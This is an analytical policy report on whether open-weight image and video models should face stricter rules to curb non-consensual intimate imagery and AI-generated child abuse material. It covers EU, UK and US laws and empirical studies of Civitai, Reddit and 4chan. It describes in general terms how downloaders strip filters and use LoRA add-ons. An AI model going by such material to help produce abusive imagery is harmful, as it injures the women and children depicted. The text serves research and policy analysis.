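The US government has generally favoured open models. In a 2024 report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, advised against restricting open weights for the time being and recommended monitoring them for new risks. President Trump later revoked the order that had commissioned the report. His administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* went further, with a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI. According to FedScoop (2025), the plan says such models have "geostrategic value" because businesses and researchers worldwide could adopt them as standards. Hugging Face's chief executive welcomed the change in a VentureBeat article, *Why open-source AI became an American national priority*.

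In August 2026 the White House showed companies a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covered only closed models and stated that nothing in it should restrict open models after release. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) defended the exemption, arguing that open and closed models have different lifecycles, so identical rules would produce paperwork without equal protection. That is a reasonable argument against identical rules, but supporters of stricter norms could use the same premise to argue for more testing of open models, since developers have only one chance to get those models' safeguards right.

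The exemption soon looked less secure. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told companies they were considering extending the framework to open models. A week later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) said the White House was reportedly preparing to do so. Later that month, the White House left open-weight AI off a list of 15 technologies critical to national security, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*. The framework is about cybersecurity and national security, so we can't infer from the exemption or its possible removal how officials would weigh the benefits of openness against sexual abuse.

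### Models that people have already downloaded

Strategic competition also supports a more practical objection to heavier duties, that restraint by one developer changes little if abusers can use another's model. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. His examples are language models, but Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Tencent also publish popular open-weight image models. American or European rules might therefore only change which models people download. Hedlin draws a different conclusion, that the United States should develop safer open-weight models that people will choose over Chinese ones.

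Even a worldwide agreement would not remove the copies that people already have. If a share d of would-be abusers switch to another model when a developer adds safeguards, the safeguards prevent only 1 − d of the cases, or one in ten when d = 0.9. This switching is a decisive objection to heavier duties only if d is very close to 1.

Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and offer three main replies. First, unskilled offenders, many of them teenagers, may give up if abuse becomes even slightly harder. Second, a model becomes more useful as more people build on it (a network effect), and early popular models shape what users expect and what other developers work on, so a careful early release can influence later ones. Third, they cite studies of online piracy. Smith (2023) found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by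 11 to 14%, and Danaher and colleagues (2017) found that ranking piracy sites lower moved users towards legal sources. Determined users could still find pirated films, but many casual users did not bother to look for them.

The piracy studies are good evidence that a safeguard can be useful without stopping everyone, but much weaker evidence of how far a developer's restraint would reduce NCII. Someone who cannot find a pirated film can buy it, whereas someone who wants a fake nude picture of a classmate has no legal substitute and may either give up or keep looking. The 11 to 14% figure also measures a rise in sales rather than the fall in piracy. Finally, the studies tested changes to search results. The closest equivalents for NCII are removing nudification apps from search engines and app stores, and removing abusive add-ons from model-sharing sites. The studies therefore support duties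 for the companies that run those services more directly than duties for model developers.

The argument that teenagers lack the skill to remove safeguards has a similar limitation. Most of them would use an app without handling the model inside it. If the app's builder can replace a safeguarded model with an older one in an afternoon, the teenager will notice no difference. A developer's safeguards affect these users only when the builder has no equally good alternative or when switching is hard.

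Network effects can also work against a safer new model, because the large collections of LoRAs for older models give abusers a reason to stay with those models. For still images, early decisions had the most influence in 2022, and developers cannot redo them now. Developers have more influence when a new ability arrives, as with realistic video in 2025, because older models lack it.

The objection that similar models are already out is a strong reason to expect little from safeguards on a model that only matches existing ones, but it is weak when a model makes abuse noticeably easier or more realistic. It also reduces the case for publishing another similar model, because if older models are good enough that abusers lose little when a new developer holds back, many illustrators and small firms will lose little too.

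## The case for one standard, and the laws that come close to it

A third position in the dispute over open-weight image models is that lawmakers should judge a model by its purpose, its function or the quality of its safeguards, regardless of how it is released. The other two sides tend to assume that the law must either single out open-weight models or spare them. Under a single standard, a nudification tool would be illegal whether people downloaded it or used it on a website, and a well-guarded image model would be lawful in either form. Several recent laws come close to this, including a ban that took effect across the European Union on December 2, 2026.

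### Equal harm and unequal means

The best argument for a single standard is that a woman whose classmates share a fake nude picture of her suffers the same humiliation whether someone made it with a downloaded model or an app. She usually can't find out which was used. If the law forbade only one of these tools, her protection would depend on the abuser's choice of software.

A single standard also avoids some classification problems when a model, such as FLUX 3 Image Klein, is available in several forms. If open and hosted models had separate rules, lawmakers would have to decide which rules applied to each copy, and companies could choose the form of release with lighter duties.

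However, even if two releases do equal harm per image, one may do much more harm in total because people use it to make far more abusive images. The argument also doesn't specify whether lawmakers should require equal results, such as a maximum rate at which abusive requests succeed, or equal effort, such as reasonable precautions.

The same result is much harder for the developer of an open-weight model to achieve. Suppose a model fulfils 20% of abusive requests. A hosted service adds one filter for requests and another for finished pictures, and each misses 10% of what it should catch. If the filters fail independently, only 0.2% of abusive requests succeed (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1). Someone who downloads the same model can remove both filters, which returns the rate to 20%, or higher after fine-tuning. A legal limit of 1% would therefore permit the hosted service and forbid the download, even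 though the model is identical. Real filters often miss the same disguised requests, so the true gap would be smaller, but the open developer would still have to meet the limit through the model alone, while the hosted service could also rely on its filters.

An equal-effort standard is fairer to open developers, but it depends heavily on what counts as "reasonable". A judge who asks what was reasonable for a developer that cannot see its users' requests is already taking the form of release into account. Supporters of a single standard can accept this because they treat the form of release as one relevant fact among several, never decisive alone, so a carefully filtered open model can pass while a careless hosted service fails.

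### The European Union's ban

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, prohibits a short list of practices. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) added two more. One ban covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material, even if it is wholly synthetic.

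Neither ban was in the European Commission's original proposal. The Council, which represents national governments, introduced them in March 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* that several European regulators were by then investigating sexualised images made with Grok. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* records a final vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions.

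The bans apply to providers, the companies that put a system on the EU market, in two situations. A provider may not offer a system whose intended purpose is to make such material, which rules out nudification apps. It also may not offer a general-purpose system if all of the following are true:

1. The system's design, training, abilities or features make such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result.
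2. Users can get that result without "significant technical modification".
3. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the result reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The lawmakers explain these conditions in the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret an EU law. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The examples in recital 12 include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, restricting use, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. Only the first two change the weights, so someone who downloads the model can remove or ignore the rest.

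Recital 12 makes some allowance for how providers release their systems. Providers that keep effective control of a system, for instance through a web interface, may need to track and report misuse. When people get round a safeguard, every provider must take corrective measures, but only those that are reasonable given how it released the system. The recital gives open-source releases as an example. A regulator could presumably expect an open developer to publish a corrected version and stop distributing the old one, but not to recall copies. The allowance is vaguer for preventive measures, which need only be "reasonable for the specific AI system".

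Much will depend on what courts regard as a significant technical modification. Switching off a separate filter is hardly significant, so an open developer probably can't rely on one. Retraining a filtered model on a large collection of sexual images probably is significant. LoRA add-ons are harder to classify, because making one involves training but using someone else's may involve only loading a file. Developers may have to answer for abuse that popular add-ons make easy if courts look at the user's effort, but they will be much safer if courts look at how far the add-on changes the model.

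The ban on intimate images is narrow. People may still generate sexual images of invented adults, cartoonish pictures and images of people who have consented, and the lawmakers defend the ban in recital 14 as a closely tailored limit on free expression. These distinctions suit hosted services better than open models, because a photograph doesn't show whether the woman in it has agreed to appear undressed. A hosted editor can require evidence of consent or refuse to undress anyone in an uploaded picture. An open model's developer has no such checkpoint, so its safest course may be to remove the model's ability to produce any sexual images, including lawful ones. Recital 12 creates a similar problem. Under it, systems meant for intimate images of real people should be distributed in a way that allows consent to be reliably collected and proved. A website can check consent before each use, but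 a private user can skip any check that comes with a download.

### Whether weights are a system

Article 2(12) of the AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from most of the Act's rules, but the exemption does not cover systems that fall under Article 5. A developer therefore cannot avoid either ban by choosing a free licence.

It is less clear that the bans apply to a file of weights, because Article 5 concerns AI "systems". Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that Article 2 lists AI systems and general-purpose AI models separately. According to Recital 97 of the original Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. On this reading, the first company to build an app around the weights puts a system on the market, not the developer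 that published only the weights.

Yet developers rarely publish weights alone. They usually add code that turns a written request into a picture, and sometimes a demonstration page, which makes the package look much more like a system. Recital 12 of the new law also describes open-source release as a way of distributing an AI system, so the lawmakers evidently expected the bans to reach at least some open releases. A narrow reading would oddly let a developer escape the bans by leaving out a few files that a competent user could easily replace. The broad reading is therefore more convincing for a typical release, but it is uncertain whether the bans cover weights published alone.

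The European Commission may clarify this. It published draft guidelines on the new bans on December 2 and is taking comments until January 8, 2027 (European Commission, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*). But such guidelines cannot settle the question. When the Commission introduced its earlier guidance on Article 5, it described that guidance as non-binding and left authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice (European Commission, *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices*).

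Other parts of the Act matter more for individuals. A person puts a system on the market only if they supply it in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not they charge for it. That probably includes a company that gives away a model to promote its business, but not a hobbyist who uploads a LoRA. The Act's duties for users also exclude people acting for purely personal reasons, so the case of a teenager who makes NCII at home is left to national criminal law.

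### The first days of the ban

National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office enforce the bans, and a company that breaks them faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. On the first day, the Commission also used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they prevent the spread of nudification apps. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* explains that the Digital Services Act can cover an AI tool built into a large platform, as Grok was, but may not cover a standalone nudification app. The AI Act helps to fill that gap.

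In *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, Mantzarlis (2026) found that nine of the ten most-visited nudification websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning of December 2. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Their main precaution seemed to be asking users to confirm that they had the subject's consent.

Mantzarlis also tested ten sites with a photorealistic picture of an invented person. None rejected it for its content, and six produced a nude result without payment. This suggests that the sites broke the law but doesn't prove it, because the ban protects only identifiable people, and a site could in principle accept an invented person and refuse a real one. Mantzarlis therefore proposes that regulators get full access to how the sites process uploads, or that testers get legal protection to use photographs that real people have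 donated for testing.

At least two of the sites sent photographs to a model they labelled Qwen, the name of Alibaba's open-weight models. A purpose-based rule works well here because regulators can act against a website that offers to undress people without first deciding whether Alibaba's safeguards were adequate. But after the website is closed, its operator still has the model and can open another site under a new name.

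### England and Wales

Mai and colleagues explain that the UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to create, possess or distribute a "CSA image generator", meaning a program or service made with the intention of creating CSAM. A program doesn't meet this definition just because it can create CSAM. The Act also created an offence for generators of intimate images of adults. The developer of a general image model therefore doesn't commit either offence merely by leaving out safeguards.

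The law treats users more evenly. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, creating an intimate image of an adult without consent is an offence whether the image is real or synthetic. The user is equally guilty whether the model is open-weight or hosted, though the form of release may greatly affect whether the police find out.

Mai and colleagues also consider a much broader route to liability. British and American guidance treats data convertible into an illegal image as equivalent to the image, so that people can't escape the law by storing pictures in a compressed file. If this applied to weights, existing image offences might extend to models. The technical evidence for treating weights this way is weak. A compressed file corresponds exactly to the pictures inside it, whereas weights hold a general method for making pictures. In one experiment that Mai and colleagues cite, researchers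 looked for copies of 350,000 of the most-duplicated training examples and recovered only 109 near-copies, or about 0.03%. LoRAs trained on very few pictures might retain more of each one, but researchers have studied them less.

The 2026 Act also contains a technology testing defence, which lets the government authorise organisations to test whether an AI system can produce CSAM or NCII. Mai and colleagues report that the defence is in force but not yet operational. The EU's ban on CSAM systems allows such testing where national law provides a defence. The United States has no comparable exemption.

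This gap is a problem for any law that requires adequate safeguards, because developers may not be able to test them lawfully. Open-weight developers have the most to gain from a workable legal defence for testing, since they depend more on testing before release.

### The United States

The main federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, covers finished images. It makes it a crime to distribute nonconsensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, but not to create or possess them. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty.

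The Act gives a victim no equivalent right against a model. A woman can have a fake picture of herself taken down within two days, while the LoRA used to make it stays online and can produce another in moments. Even a website that wanted to help her would have difficulty identifying the model. Mai and colleagues note that platforms can recognise known images by comparing digital fingerprints, but that no equivalent exists for models made to depict a particular victim. The obvious check is to generate pictures with the model and compare them with her photograph, but this could create further intimate images of her.

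Some states regulate the tools themselves, and they use four different tests:

- **Safeguards.** Under Arkansas's Act 827, a developer's liability for a deepfake depends on whether it had reasonable safeguards.
- **Sole intent.** The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing CSAM or NCII.
- **Design.** Tennessee's HB 0769 makes it a crime to knowingly possess, distribute or produce a tool designed for creating CSAM.
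- **Function.** Minnesota's HF 1606 prohibits anyone who controls a website, software or other service from letting users nudify a picture of an identifiable person, or from advertising such a service.

The Texas test is the easiest to evade, because a developer that can show any genuine second purpose falls outside it. Tennessee's is broader in that respect but does not protect adults. Minnesota's HF 1606 does not consider intention, so a photo editor's other uses are no defence if it also undresses people. However, it exempts services that require the "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill by a human creator". This protects professional image-editing software, but it may also protect open-weight models that are difficult to set up.

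### Proving what a model is for

A law based on purpose is much easier to apply to a website that advertises nudification than to an unlabelled file on a seized laptop. Mai and colleagues found no prosecutions under the British or American laws on generators that could serve as a guide. They expect future cases to rely on surrounding evidence, such as where a model circulated, how its maker advertised it, and any prompts or filenames on the device.

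Without such evidence, investigators have to examine the model itself. Showing that it can produce sexual images does not prove much, since many general models can. Researchers have tried to use a technique called membership inference to establish whether particular pictures were in the training data. It works best on small add-ons that have learned a few pictures too closely, as LoRAs made for abuse often have, but investigators must already know which pictures to test for. In an NCII case, they may also have to show that the maker trained the add-on on pictures of a particular woman together with nude or sexual images.

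Another method, Gaussian probing, tests a LoRA without generating any images, so the tester avoids creating illegal ones. The tester feeds random noise through the base model with the LoRA attached and records the network's internal activity. A classifier then checks whether that activity resembles the activity produced by LoRAs made for CSAM. Existing versions recognise types of content but not particular people, which makes them less useful for NCII.

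Even a fairly accurate test can produce many false accusations. Suppose a website hosts 100,000 add-ons, 1,000 of them made for abuse, and a test catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. The test would flag 900 abusive add-ons and 1,980 innocent ones, so more than two-thirds of the flags would be wrong. A website could use such a test to decide which uploads its staff should inspect, but a criminal court would need much stronger evidence.

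Mai and colleagues also discuss comparing an altered model with the original. If fine-tuning has added a harmful ability that the base model lacked, whoever fine-tuned it is a natural target for liability. The principle is sensible, but abusers can combine files that are harmless separately. One may be a general tool for filling in areas of a photograph and another a LoRA of a woman's face. Neither specialises in sexual images, yet together they may be enough to make NCII.

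### Three cases compared

Applying these laws to the same three cases shows how they differ in practice. In the first, a company releases a general open-weight model that can produce sexual images and has no safeguards. In the second, a private individual trains a LoRA on ordinary photographs of a real woman and uploads it. In the third, a company runs a hosted editor that alters whatever photographs its customers supply. Courts have yet to test most of these rules, so the results below are the most likely readings.

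| Law | General open model without safeguards | LoRA of a real woman | Hosted editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 5 | Probably banned, if the release counts as a system | Probably outside the ban by itself, but a business may not combine it with a model to offer nude images of her without consent | Lawful only with adequate safeguards |
| England and Wales, generator offences | Lawful unless the developer intended abuse | Potentially an offence, if prosecutors can prove that its maker intended intimate images | Lawful unless the company intended abuse |
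| TAKE IT DOWN Act | No duty to remove the model | No duty to remove the LoRA, only NCII that people post | No duty to change the editor |
| Arkansas | The state can sue the developer if someone makes a deepfake with it | Unclear whether the maker of an add-on is a developer | The state can sue if someone makes a deepfake and safeguards were not reasonable |
| Texas | Lawful, because it has other purposes | Unlawful only if abuse was its sole purpose | Lawful, because it has other purposes |
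| Tennessee | Lawful unless designed for CSAM | Outside the law, because the woman is an adult | Lawful unless designed for CSAM |
| Minnesota | Probably exempt if users need substantial skill | Unclear, because using a LoRA may take much less skill than making one | Unlawful if customers can use it to nudify identifiable people |

None of these rules sets a separate standard for open-weight models, but several affect them differently from hosted services. Minnesota's is the clearest example. A company that puts a model behind a simple nudification website breaks the law, while a developer that publishes the same model for skilled users may not. The law could later apply to that developer too, if someone else writes a program that makes the model easy to run at home.

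Intention-based laws can affect hosted and open-weight general models differently, even though they look equally lenient towards both. A hosted company may have records showing that many customers use its editor for nudification. If it keeps promoting the feature anyway, prosecutors have some evidence of its intent. The developer of a downloaded model never receives those records, so it is more believable that it didn't know about the misuse.

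Safeguard-based laws put more pressure on open developers than on hosted services, because open developers cannot fix the copies people already have. European regulators can consider this when deciding which corrections are reasonable, and courts in Arkansas may do the same. If they make too much allowance for it, open developers will meet a lower standard and victims will lose the equal protection that justified a single rule. Without enough allowance, though, the rule will effectively ban capable open-weight image models.

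## How much misuse comes from altered open models

How strict such rules should be depends partly on how much abuse involves open-weight models and their derivatives. Nobody has measured this directly, because researchers can't see what people do with downloaded models on their own computers. Instead, they count what is publicly visible, such as add-ons on model-sharing sites, paid requests and images on forums. The counts are large, but most don't measure the number of people harmed.

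### Models of real people

For *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt collected the public records of every Civitai model tagged "Celebrity" from the site's launch in November 2022 to December 2024. They found 34,439 models with 14,908,183 downloads in total, an average of about 433 per model. Four in five of the models were LoRAs. Not all the subjects were famous, and at least one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

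The widely quoted finding that 96% of these models target women comes from a separate sample. Hawkins and colleagues read the names and descriptions of 15,349 models based on Stable Diffusion or Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged that 2,083 were meant to depict real people, and 2,008 of those depicted women. The result probably holds for the larger set too, since 97 of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models depicted women.

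It is much harder to tell how many of the models people used for NCII. Only 14.5% carried the tag "sexy", and fewer than 0.4% carried "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work, meaning explicit material). But Civitai's rules already prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a good reason to avoid those tags. A LoRA that has learned only a woman's face can still produce NCII when someone combines it with an explicit model. Some people presumably also used these models for harmless fan art. The figure of 34,439 therefore counts models that could make NCII and does not show how often people used them to do so.

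Downloads have the same weakness, since one person might download 200 models and use none, while another downloads one and makes thousands of pictures. The count also leaves out untagged and privately shared models, and it is out of date. According to a note added to the press release, *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), Civitai promised in May 2025 to remove all models of identifiable people. The release also discloses that Hawkins worked during the study for Google DeepMind, which makes hosted image models, though Google did not fund the research.

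Wagner and Cetinic (2025) found a similar total in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, using data on 231,252 models and 40.6 million images gathered from Civitai over almost the same period. About 15% of the 221,304 add-ons in their data, or roughly 33,000, imitated a particular person. Both research groups studied the same website, so their agreement doesn't show what people share elsewhere.

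### Why explicit content is only a proxy

Wagner and Cetinic also found that the share of images on Civitai rated unsuitable for general audiences rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. Not all of these images are pornographic, because the category starts at the equivalent of a PG-13 film and includes revealing clothes and violence, such as a woman in a bikini or a wounded soldier. The automated classifiers that help rate the images are also more likely to wrongly label pictures of women as explicit. The trend towards sexualised images is clear, but the 80% figure is a poor measure of NCII because many of the people and characters in the pictures are invented, and about 30% of the models on the site were tagged "anime".

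Civitai lets users offer a reward, in a virtual currency, to anyone who makes the image or model they describe. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers all 4,847 publicly available requests from October 2023 to January 2025. Almost half were explicit, and 62% asked for a LoRA, a small add-on that alters a model. Only 323 requests, or 6.7%, were for a real person, and 289 of those were for women. Only 24 of the 323 had explicit example pictures. On these figures, about 1% of the explicit requests were for a real, identifiable person.

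The true share is probably higher. Ghosh and colleagues used a language model to find requests for real people, but it refused to process the most explicit pictures. For requests with those pictures, they gave it only the title and description, so it would have missed a woman whom the requester identified only by her photograph. The other 299 requests for real people had milder example pictures, but a buyer who received a LoRA could still have used it to make NCII. Civitai banned requests for real people in August 2024, during the study, which gave users a reason to disguise them. The study also covers only a small, cheap market. Buyers paid an average of $6 for explicit requests, and many people who want NCII would not need to hire anyone.

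General statistics on explicit content are a misleading measure of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). One model could be very popular for explicit drawings of invented characters but rarely used on real people, while another could power a busy nudification app whose customers never post their pictures on a public website. Kamachee and colleagues still used explicit content as a proxy when they compared video models, because searching for NCII itself would have raised ethical and legal problems.

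### Which video models people use for explicit content

Kamachee and colleagues began with ten families of open-weight video models, each downloaded more than 10,000 times from Hugging Face in the previous month. They searched for each family's name on three explicit Reddit forums and three general ones about AI images and video, then calculated each family's share of the hits in each group.

Alibaba's Wan 2.x received 40.08% of the hits on the explicit subreddits and 15.79% on the general ones. Dividing the first share by the second gives its ratio:

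40.08 ÷ 15.79 = 2.54.

A ratio above 1 means a model is more prominent in explicit discussions than in general ones. It doesn't mean that most people use the model for explicit content. Suppose the ten families had 1,000 hits on the explicit subreddits and 10,000 on the general ones. Wan would have 401 explicit hits and 1,579 general ones, so about four-fifths of its hits would be on the general forums even though its ratio is 2.54.

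Kamachee and colleagues repeated the calculation for altered models on Civitai and on a site that archives Civitai's content, and again for videos on Civitai. They concluded that people disproportionately used four families for explicit content. The ratios for those four were as follows:

| Model family | Reddit discussions | Altered models | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
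| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.90 | 0.89 | No data |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 |
| LTX-Video | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 |

Only Wan has a ratio above 1 on every measure, so the evidence against the other three is mixed. Wan's ratio falls almost to 1 for videos on Civitai, where it accounts for 94% of the explicit videos and 91% of the others. People there use Wan for most explicit videos because they use it for nearly all videos. Some of the Reddit hits may also be accidental, because one search term was "Wan", which is a common surname and an English word.

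The main ranking covers only open-weight models, so it cannot show how much explicit content comes from hosted services. In a separate comparison that included the hosted Grok Imagine, Kamachee and colleagues found that it accounted for 12.7% of the explicit discussions and had a ratio of 0.58. Wan's ratio was 1.39 in that comparison but 2.54 in the main ranking. Adding a model with a ratio below 1 to both totals should have raised Wan's ratio, so the two sets of figures can't have come from the same totals. The researchers also collected the data in November 2025, a month before the mass misuse of Grok on X. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that open models are worse than hosted ones, but the main analysis does show that a single open-weight model can dominate explicit AI video.

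### What people request and share on 4chan

In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied NCII more directly by collecting 80,366 posts over 41 days in early 2026 from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where some users request sexual images and others make them. With the help of automated classifiers, they counted 24,105 AI-generated sexual images and videos of real people. They estimate that 55.8% of these depicted non-celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier work, and conclude that abusers have moved from public figures to people they know.

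Private individuals are clearly major targets on this board. They were the subjects of about three-quarters of the 16,876 requests that Cui and colleagues identified. Their comparison with earlier work is much less convincing, because they give no source for the 4.7% and earlier researchers studied different places online. For example, *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined a website that has since closed. Its rules allowed only well-known celebrities as targets, though its operators rarely enforced them. The 4chan board has no such rule, so some of the apparent change may be a difference between websites.

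Results vary even within 4chan. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) analysed 282,154 comments from a different board between June and November 2025. They identified 6,098 posts that requested celebrities and only 190 that requested private individuals. But they examined only the text of each post, so they would miss a request that consisted of a classmate's photograph and the word "please". Most requests on that board had no identifiable target. The true share of private individuals was almost certainly higher, but it is impossible to say by how much.

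The 55.8% figure is also somewhat uncertain. The classifier that separated celebrities from other people was right for 88 of 100 test images. If all its errors were minor celebrities mistaken for private individuals, the true share of private individuals would be about 44%. The figure is also a share of images and videos, and the share of victims could be quite different. Cui and colleagues found 2,700 different celebrities in their data but did not count the private individuals, who appeared in about 13,400 items. If each private individual appeared in two items, there would be about 6,700 of them, or 71% of all victims.

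Cui and colleagues also provide the best evidence of which models people use for NCII. A commercial detector that estimates which model made a picture attributed 42.4% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and 15.3% to Flux. It attributed 66.5% of the videos to Wan. These estimates are rough, because the researchers always accepted the detector's top result and did not report how often it was right. They also had to leave out 2,363 edited photographs in which only the clothed areas had changed, the kind of image many nudification apps produce, because the detector often classified them as real.

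A model's name does not show where someone ran it. A picture from Stable Diffusion may come from a copy on the abuser's own computer or from a website that runs the model for its customers. The developers of Wan and Flux also offer them as hosted services. The results therefore support the claim that open-weight models dominate on this board, but not that most abusers there downloaded one.

Hosted services play some part. Medeiros and colleagues found about 10,000 mentions of models on the other board, of which 12.9% were of Grok and 11.7% were of Stable Diffusion by name. Stable Diffusion's share would probably be higher if it included derivative models with their own names. On Reddit, they found links to 54 commercial nudification apps, whose customers may never learn which model the app uses.

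Counts of LoRAs miss much of the harm to private individuals. Cui and colleagues found 864 explicit LoRAs of particular people among the models shared on the board, and nearly all the subjects they could identify were female celebrities. Users can easily collect enough pictures of an actress to train a LoRA, and many others will want the result. But abusers can edit or animate a single photograph of a private individual without a LoRA of that person, so this abuse does not appear in the counts, and removing every LoRA of a real person from the internet would not prevent it.

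### Reports of child sexual abuse material

The figures for CSAM come mainly from two organisations that receive reports. Kamachee and colleagues quote the IWF's finding that the number of photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse it discovered rose by 26,362% between 2024 and 2025. The IWF found 13 such videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. That is a very serious increase, but the percentage depends heavily on the tiny starting number. If analysts had found 26 videos in 2024, the same 2025 total would have been a rise of about 13,100%. The IWF also counts only what its analysts find or receive, so its totals depend partly on where they look.

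The American figures are even harder to interpret, because most of the increase in 2025 reflects one company's checks on its data. Reports involving generative AI to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) rose by 1,325% in 2024, to 67,000, and passed 1 million in 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found abuse images in data it had gathered for training AI models. Each of those images is evidence of a crime against a child, but finding one in training data does not mean that anyone used AI to make it.

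Medeiros and colleagues cite a more relevant figure, the more than 30,000 reports made to NCMEC in 2025 of users who tried to make CSAM by uploading pictures or writing requests. Companies can report only the attempts they see, so these reports must come mainly from hosted services. A hosted service that checks requests carefully will report many attempts, including ones it blocked, while someone running a downloaded model at home produces no report unless the images later surface. Comparing reports from different companies would therefore make the most careful hosted services look worst and open-weight models look almost harmless.

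### Victims and the tools used against them

No study shows what share of victims were targeted using downloaded models, hosted open models or fully hosted services, and even the total number of victims is very uncertain. Indicator's *Synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery* cites a March 2025 Thorn survey in which 6% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said someone had targeted them with deepfake nudes, which Indicator estimates would mean about 1 million teenagers. Medeiros and colleagues cite at least 600 identified victims in school cases across 28 countries since 2023. The survey relies on self-reports, and the school figure covers only incidents that became known, so the true number probably lies between them. Neither source shows which tools the abusers used.

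Image counts also cannot establish whether hosted or open-weight models harm more people overall. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, more than 100 times as many as they found on the 4chan board in 41 days. A single hosted service can clearly cause harm on an enormous scale. But many of the Grok images may show the same people or be less explicit, and the 4chan total includes only images that people chose to post.

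Private use is the largest gap in the evidence. People trained 446,000 LoRAs through Civitai in 2024, nearly twice the total number of models that Wagner and Cetinic found publicly available there after two years. People also commission models privately. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces*, a study of the freelance website Fiverr, identified 593 listings for explicit AI work, including some from sellers who offered to train custom models. A model delivered to one customer never appears on a sharing site, and its output may never leave that customer's computer, so the person depicted may not know the pictures exist.

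It is also unclear how much of the abuse would have happened if developers had not released the weights. The marginal-risk framework requires this figure, but researchers can only estimate it. Hawkins and colleagues saw a sharp rise in new models of real people in August 2024, the month Black Forest Labs released Flux. By December 2024, 44.3% of the new Flux LoRAs on Civitai depicted real people. This is good evidence that people quickly adopted Flux to depict real people, but without Flux some of them would have trained LoRAs of the same people for Stable Diffusion.

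Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, demonstrate a method that could help. They studied what happened on three other websites after Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the marketplace that Han and colleagues had examined shut down a week later. To estimate what would otherwise have happened, they used a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of similar activity that the event should not affect. In this case it was the number of posts in other pornographic categories on the same sites. If Yₜ is the number of posts of AI-generated fakes in week t, and Xⱼₜ is the number in comparison category j, the estimated effect is

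Yₜ − Σⱼ wⱼXⱼₜ,

where the researchers choose the weights wⱼ so that the weighted average closely matches Y before the event. Posts of fakes afterwards stayed at or above the level that this method predicted.

Researchers could apply the same method to the release of a major open-weight model by checking whether the number of fakes rose more than activity in other categories. One release would not be enough, because a new app or a news story in the same month could also explain a rise. Comparing several releases, some with careful safeguards and some without, would give a much better estimate. The method would still capture only what people post publicly.

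To learn which tools abusers use, researchers would need to start with victims instead of models. They could take a random sample of cases from police forces, schools and helplines, and trace each image to the software that made it. With 1,000 cases, the margin of error for each tool's share would be about three percentage points. The image alone would rarely identify the software, so investigators would also need the abuser's device or the app's records. Reported cases also differ from unreported ones, so the researchers would need to add anonymous surveys of people who make such images.

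Companies hold much of the remaining information. The operators of nudification apps know which models they run and how many photographs their customers upload. Hosted services know how many abusive requests they block, and independent auditors could estimate how many they miss. If regulators required both kinds of company to publish these figures in a common format, the public could compare misuse of hosted open models with misuse of fully hosted services. Misuse of downloaded models would still be the hardest to measure, and any estimate would depend on seized devices and on what people are willing to admit.

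## How well hosted services prevent misuse

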